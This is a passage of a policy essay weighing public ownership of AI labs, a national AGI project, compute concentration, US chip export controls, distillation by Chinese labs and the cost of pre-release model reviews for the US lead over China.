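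The bill's supporters might welcome the overlap between owner and regulator, because they want the public's directors to stop dangerous releases from inside the company. That could work if the commissioners cared more about safety than about the fund's income. But Congress would come to rely on that income, and a senator who had promised voters $1,000 a year would not want the most profitable model kept off the market, even if it was dangerous.

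The conflict of interest would be much smaller if the government held non-voting shares in a fund that invested across the whole economy, as OpenAI's paper suggests, while a separate regulator applied release rules written by Congress. The fund would then lose little if the regulator blocked one model. But the public would receive less of the gain if AI companies grew much faster than the rest of the economy.

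### Seizure of property

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes Sanders's plan as seizing property. The plan includes none of the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes property. Sanders answers by calling the transfer an excise tax. Congress has broad power to tax and doesn't compensate companies for the profits it taxes. But ordinary taxes don't give the government half the votes in a company, and a court might treat the transfer as a taking despite the label. The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Opponents could argue that this rule applies because the bill taxes ownership of a company instead of its activity.

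Supporters reply that the companies took other people's work first, and the bill's findings accuse a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and others. If the tax is meant to compensate for that, the people whose work trained the models, many of whom live outside the United States, have a stronger claim than people who published nothing. An equal payment to every American makes more sense as a way to share a windfall than as compensation.

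A gift avoids the constitutional problem if it is voluntary, but a lab waiting for permission to release a model may not feel free to refuse. A lab may also hope to win goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5 per cent offer read more like a "political move" than a plan to benefit the public.

### Flight abroad

Policy analysts told The Center Square that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies offshore. The simplest way for a company to leave would be to put itself under a new foreign parent and keep operating as before. The bill would generally still treat the company as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new parent, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income. A company could avoid this treatment if it had substantial business in its new home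 country.

Large data centres are also hard to move. The greater risk is probably that new companies would start abroad. A researcher planning a lab could choose London or Toronto, and investors would have a strong reason to encourage that. Altman's 5 per cent would give far fewer people a reason to leave.

### Bailouts

A government that owns shares in a lab may be reluctant to let it fail. Kimball (2026) makes this objection from the right in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, and the World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) makes it from the left, calling Sanders's plan a state bailout of AI monopolies. Lichtenberg wrote that it is "a bailout in a blazer" to take a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year.

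That description fits a purchase better than Sanders's tax, which would give the companies no money. His bill also bans the fund from helping an insolvent company or preventing its failure. But Congress could still vote for a rescue with other money, and it would face more pressure to do so if millions of voters were receiving payments that depended on the companies.

Governments also rescue companies they don't own. In the 2008 financial crisis, the federal government supported banks, insurers and carmakers, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* recounts. If it would rescue a large AI lab anyway, taxpayers would be better off already owning some of the shares, because they would have benefited from the lab's good years. This argument supports a government stake only if ownership does not make a rescue much more likely.

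### Political direction

The American Action Forum expects suppliers to start asking "who has the best relationship with the White House" instead of who has the best product. That resembles the fusion of companies and government that Sacks warned about, and the goals in Sanders's bill would allow it. A director could cite worker welfare to block a model that replaces office staff, or financial solvency to approve it. Companies would struggle to predict which goal directors would put first, and that could change after an election.

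Supporters of public ownership reply that private executives also make political choices, and voters cannot remove them. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes for their "civic dividends". This is a good argument for giving the public a say, but half the votes in every large AI company is much more power than the argument requires. A golden share limited to a short list of decisions would let elected officials stop a foreign takeover without letting them choose a lab's products.

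The public would also need to see how the government used its shares. The administration already has stakes in roughly 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's estimate, and Fortune found no public securities filings for those that are not listed on a stock exchange. Sanders's commission would have to disclose much more. Fortune also reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had sharply raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that a trust managed by his children holds his assets. Sanders's bill would bar commissioners, but not the president who appoints them, from owning AI shares.

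## The case for a single national project and state-directed computing

Public ownership would change who profits from AI companies, but the companies would still compete. Supporters of a national project want to end that competition at the frontier. The government would pool the leading companies' compute, staff and secrets under one command, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people. No such project exists, but a few American companies already own most of the computing power it would need.

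### Who owns the computing now

Ownership of the largest AI supercomputers has shifted from governments to companies. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at an Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had more than 50 times Summit's performance. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied about 500 machines and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The United States hosted about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent.

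The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share is probably even higher.

Since then the total has grown quickly and ownership become more concentrated. World capacity had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A newer breakdown by location, Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, gives the United States 77.6 per cent and China 10.8 per cent. It covers 482 clusters but misses many others, so China's apparent decline may partly reflect which machines researchers could find.

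The US government owns little computing capacity by comparison. In *Genesis Mission*, a presentation on an Energy Department programme, Myshatyn (2026) puts the power demand of the department's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts. That is about an eighth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

The labs that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. The table combines estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with information on ownership from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

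| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Likely range | Who mainly owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

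The five labs together used about 6 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 40 per cent of the world total. A government that wanted to pool this compute would have to deal with cloud companies as well as labs. It would also have to decide what to do about the labs' customers, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products, which roughly a billion people use.

### The argument for pooling

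Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that nothing else would work.

His main reason is the risk of theft. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if that became its top priority. Good enough security would require help from American intelligence agencies, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, research in rooms built for handling secrets, and physical protection for data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, describing every frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Outsiders can't check that claim, but a president who believed it would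 have a strong reason to act.

Aschenbrenner also wants a proper chain of command. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and objects to one chief executive controlling it. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries. He contrasts this with the labs' special governance structures, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. His argument is the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives on a much larger scale, and it depends on AI becoming as powerful as he expects.

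A single project could also allow more time for safety work. A lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but a national project with a clear lead over China could delay a training run by three months without falling behind an American competitor. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if the technology were changing every week. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

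In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its leading recommendation. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for military orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies.

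The commission asks Congress only to reach AGI first, and its recommendation does not mention safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the country can slow down without falling behind.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes building caution into the project's organisation. One team would manage the risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Another division would plan for stolen model weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. Other proposals involve several countries. Aschenbrenner suggests a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments, though Forethought does not plan to continue most of that work.

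### What Apollo-scale spending would buy

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, worked out what the larger sum could train:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware.
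2. Each dollar buys about 22 billion operations a second at first, and 30 per cent more each year as chips improve. After three years the project has chips capable of about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second.
3. Using less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, but real training runs achieve only about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum.
4. Over 100 days, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

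This is nearly 6,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its 2023 flagship model. Spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would buy half as much. Berg and Ho also estimated the compute by assuming that the project took over most of the country's AI chips, and got about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A training run that large would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that power if the government gave the project priority.

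The July 2025 analysis projected that such a project would reach that scale by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. But the calculation assumes three years of spending, which has not begun. If the project started in 2027 and bought all its own chips, it would finish around the end of 2029, when private companies might reach the same scale anyway.

Epoch AI puts private AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, about four times Apollo's peak. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Another $244 billion from the government would help less than the figure suggests, because one company makes nearly all the leading chips and cannot expand production quickly, so much of the money might only push up prices.

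Most of the gain would therefore have to come from pooling the labs' compute. By the table's figures, combining all five labs would give one project 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that is worth about nine months of progress. Berg and Ho estimated about a year. Both estimates are too high because they leave out the time it takes to merge rival teams and the chips that existing customers need. Nine months could matter a great deal in a close race, but it is a modest gain for ending competition among American labs.

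### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to state-directed AI computing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department leads it, and more than 15 agencies, including the Pentagon, take part, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

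The order calls for a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud systems. Scientists would use it to train models on federal research data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The platform was still unfinished in May 2026, when Myshatyn described what it would be "once complete".

So far the mission has mostly funded research. It had 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device. In another, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is developing AI that can run particle accelerators. Federal commitments to the mission exceed $5 billion, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt,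 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

The Genesis Mission depends heavily on companies. In October, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total is about a twentieth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built its own factories, Genesis borrows private machines, and it gives the government no authority over any frontier lab.

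Genesis could still make a national project easier to start. The order requires a platform "capable of supporting large-scale model training", as the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes it. The Energy Department has also long run secret laboratories, and its staff are learning to work with the AI companies through Genesis.

### Nationalisation by contract and clearance

Aschenbrenner expects the Pentagon to deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the government to seize a lab outright. The cloud companies, labs and government might form a joint venture, and labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products again, just as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

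A company could lose its independence through steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose intelligence agencies help a lab secure its data centres, as Memorandum 11 already allows, and advise it to put its most sensitive research behind the same protection. Only staff with security clearances can then work on the best models. The lab signs large defence contracts, and a priority rating puts the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. Officials also review each model before release. The government now influences whom the lab hires, which customers it serves first and when it can sell, though private investors still own all the shares.

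Some of these pieces existed in 2026. Anthropic had a top secret facility clearance, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and Lutnick obtained a promise of cooperation on Anthropic's future models. A gradual takeover might avoid both a vote in Congress and the compensation that open nationalisation would require. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that Congress should be involved and that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders.

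Other events of 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's prediction badly. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth threatened to compel it to supply Claude but then excluded the company. Trump has said that he won't nationalise the labs. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that Aschenbrenner's premises about the technology are believable but that a government takeover doesn't follow from them. The government can treat a technology as vital and still choose to buy it or regulate it, as it does with most of its weapons.

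Requiring clearances would also exclude some talented people from the project, because clearances normally go only to US citizens and the labs employ many foreigners. The government could make exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

An American project might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with methods that could range from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A programme whose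 stated purpose is "racing to and acquiring" AGI looks very much like such a bid.

Supporters of a national project can reply that China would fear a private American lab just as much if it were about to build the same system. They can argue that the danger comes from the race, whoever runs the project, and that a government can at least defend its data centres. That is partly right, but a rival can more easily tolerate a lab selling chatbots than a declared military programme.

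The threat may also be less credible than its nuclear counterpart. A missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee would risk war with a nuclear power. A cyberattack would be safer for the attacker but might delay the project by only a few weeks. Leaders would struggle to agree on when a large training run becomes a bid for dominance. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training across several sites as electricity runs short, which would make a single strike less effective.

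*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind is stable only if each country can see its rivals' projects and disrupt them. Security would have to be good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside the project. A national project is meant to keep China out completely. If it did, Chinese leaders would have to guess how advanced the American project was, and might attack early because they feared the worst. Supporters therefore need a way to reassure rivals without giving them the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a unit to develop methods of verifying international limits on AI, including controls built into the chips, but these methods would help only if China agreed to limits too.

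### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones and finds it very unclear which would be better. Its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. It also questions whether a single project would deliver the speed, caution and security that its supporters expect.

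Pooled compute would speed up American development, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. The Manhattan Project started badly. Aschenbrenner writes that Fermi waited months to get only $6,000 from the government's first uranium committee, and that the physicist Leo Szilard believed slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. China might also respond to an American project by merging its own labs, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

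The argument about time for safety has a political weakness. Forethought points out that if the government justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. They could stop without losing business to a competitor, but they would have to explain the delay to a Congress that had paid for a race. A law binding every private lab could also make a pause possible without a merger, if Congress passed it in time.

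Merging the labs would also remove some useful checks. Competitors have reason to look for faults in each other's models, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could run the same tasks on other companies' models to show that the danger was not unique to it. A single project would leave no comparable American model to test and few outside experts able to spot a mistake.

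Supporters can answer that one organisation can still try several approaches. The Manhattan Project developed different methods of enriching uranium at once, and a national AI project could fund competing safety teams. But those teams would share a budget and a boss, and a researcher whose warnings were ignored would have no rival lab to join. The best argument for having fewer projects is that each one is another chance for a disastrous error. If a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, the risk would depend more on the least careful lab than on the average one.

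One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but a successful spy would get everything at once. Despite the Manhattan Project's military guards and strict secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Forethought thinks a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. Centralisation might therefore do more to stop terrorists and small states than to stop China, the potential thief that worries Aschenbrenner most.

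When several labs work on the same ideas, those ideas are only as secure as the weakest lab. The government could require every frontier lab to meet the same strict security standard, and lend them the expertise to do it, instead of merging them. The labs would probably pay for this because they have so much revenue at stake. It would not unify command or pool compute, but it would address much of the risk of theft while leaving the labs free to compete.

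## Does restriction protect the American lead over China?

Supporters of a national project want to stay ahead of China by merging American labs, while accelerationists want to do it by leaving them alone. Officials who restrict chip sales and model access share that goal, and argue that China would be closer behind if its companies could freely buy American chips, copy model weights and use the best models. Opponents argue that restrictions slow American companies and push foreign customers to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Both effects can happen at once, so the dispute is about which is bigger. The answer may differ between chips and models, because chips have to be physically shipped while anyone with an account can query a model.

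### The October 2022 rules

Of these restrictions, export controls on chips have the longest record. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just inside the limits, and Commerce restricted those too a year later. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said it used about 2,000 of the slower chips to train V3, the base for the model that made it famous in January 2025.

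China still has far less computing power than the United States. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese chips have not made up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand.

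The controls can't explain the whole difference. American cloud companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and nobody can observe what China would have built with free access to Nvidia's chips.

Critics of the restrictions point to China's home market, where Nvidia's share fell from roughly 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025 and Chinese makers took 41 per cent, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that Washington may be helping Huawei and its competitor Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. Chipmakers do improve by selling, because sales pay for research and customers write software for the chips they own. But Huawei's main problem now seems to be making enough good chips, not finding buyers. If so, the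 restrictions on chipmaking machines hold it back more than the restrictions on Nvidia help it. That balance would shift if Huawei solved its manufacturing problem.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained many of the chips the rules were meant to deny them. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

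Estimates of chip smuggling to China rely heavily on customs records that don't match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they need. That is about four-fifths of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. One clue is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Part of this gap arises because China logs a server's country of origin while Taiwan logs the country it ships to. The customs category also includes ordinary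 servers that are legal to sell. More suspiciously, servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis reserves much of its data for paying customers, so outsiders can check the trade figures but not the 1.5 gigawatts.

Smugglers use several routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, describes purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

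Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about as much as Meta's AI lab was using a year earlier. A forecast made before Commerce tightened the rules in November had it reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

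These figures suggest that the controls have protected less of the American lead than they could have, because they have been poorly enforced. They also suggest that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, since few companies would pay a smuggler for something they could easily buy at home.

### The Diffusion Rule and the revenue deals

President Biden's officials tried to close such routes in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set few limits on chip purchases by close allies, capped purchases by most other countries, and banned nearly all sales to China and other adversaries. The rule divided the European Union, placing Germany among the close allies and Poland among the capped countries.

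Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies then spent about 18 months unsure which parts still applied. Because Commerce never enforced the rule, it provides no evidence about how such a system would affect Chinese compute, but it does show that allied opposition can help defeat a control before enforcement begins.

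The administration then moved towards allowing chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. In August it agreed to license H20 sales if Nvidia paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue, and AMD accepted similar terms for its own chip. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share.

These deals are hard to defend on security grounds, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. They also raise legal problems, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The better defence is the accelerationists' argument that Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips become locked in, so Huawei loses customers and the United States keeps some influence.

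Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and by May 2026 Nvidia's sales forecast included no data-centre chip sales in China, according to Mills. Without large sales, the deals could produce neither much revenue nor much dependence. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

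### The rule in force since November 2026

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Commerce's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a Commerce measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, so the rule covers projects far below the frontier. Operators of linked data centres have to add their sites together.

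The administration dropped worldwide licensing, but it now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it fears diversion. American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions are exempt.

The new rule regulates shipments and transfers of physical chips, so it avoids a legal difficulty in the order against Anthropic, which had to treat a customer's use of a model as an export. Morrison Foerster still thinks the rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies were legal. The rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, so the published controls now focus on chips and the compute they provide.

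It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese compute, because existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk future restrictions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) already reports tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The government wanted to stop some of that business, so it wouldn't count all of it as a loss. A large gap may remain because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

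### How far behind China is

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model,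 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other methods mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI averages the lag on its own capability index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with private ones. Two estimates deal only with hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks on simulated networks.

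| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, Mythos 5 against Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months between releases |

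The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to doubt the shorter estimates. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look better than it is. All these methods also leave out models that labs have built but not released. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

The hacking estimates matter most for security. In June 2026 the government barred nearly all foreigners from Mythos 5. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests, although neither model completed the hardest test.

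### How distillation gets around the controls

Distillation lets a Chinese lab train on an American model's answers without owning the chips that trained that model or stealing its weights. The American company has already paid for the computing behind those answers, and the Chinese lab can reuse each one. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

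Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The White House first accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports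 that the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data from malicious distillation.

They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development. When American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

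One American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. The size of the gap doesn't show who is right, because a lab that mostly copies would trail by the months it takes to collect answers and train on them, and a lab that did its own research with fewer chips might trail by just as much. Better evidence would come from seeing whether Chinese progress slows if American companies learn to block distillation.

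Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The United States would therefore also lose something by cutting off all exchange.

Distillation gives security officials their best reason to restrict access to a finished model. If only trusted partners can use the model, Chinese labs can collect few of its answers to train their own models on. A ban on foreign users is much less effective, because the distillers already hide behind false accounts, resellers and proxy services. The agencies suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

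### What a 30-day review costs

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, models released 30 days later could handle tasks about 21 per cent longer. A month's delay therefore deprives users of a noticeable improvement, but one much smaller than a new generation of models would bring.

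Review delays don't add up from one model to the next. If every American model is held for a 30-day review, the tenth is released 30 days late, not 300. The developer can also use a model during its review to help build the next one. Delays would accumulate only if a lab needed revenue or feedback from one release before it could start the next.

How much a delay helps China depends on how much Chinese labs rely on distillation. If they mostly learn from American models, a late American release delays them too, and the gap barely changes. If they progress mainly through their own work, they gain up to 30 days. An official who attributes most of China's progress to distillation should therefore worry less that a review will help China.

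The size of the gap matters more. The table assumes that China gains the full length of any delay, and uses METR's doubling rate.

| | Three-month gap | Nine-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lead lost to a 30-day review | One third | One ninth |
| Share lost to a 90-day review | All of it | One third |
| Length of tasks the leading American model can do, compared with the best Chinese one | 1.8 times | 5.7 times |
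| Time until foreigners can get an equally good Chinese model | 3 months | 9 months |

If Chinese models are three months behind, restricting an American model does a lot of harm and achieves little. A foreign customer who loses access can switch to a slightly weaker Chinese model, and a hostile government can soon download something equally good. The 90-day review in Trump's draft order could have used up the entire public lead. If the gap is nine months, the same restriction does relatively little harm and keeps a dangerous ability out of general circulation for most of a year. A close race therefore makes restricting models harder to defend, although officials often cite it as a reason to do so. It does strengthen the case for chip controls, which are meant to stop the gap from closing.

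A review triggered by a model's hacking ability should be judged against the American lead in hacking, which is five to seven months. A 30-day review would use at most a seventh to a fifth of that lead. That seems acceptable if defenders use the time well, but they have to get patches to users quickly. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from patches that had not yet reached users.

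### Foreign customers and governments

The June order against Anthropic made no exception for allies, even Britain, which had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. Foreign customers can't vote in American elections, so they have even less say than American start-ups over whether the government issues another such order.

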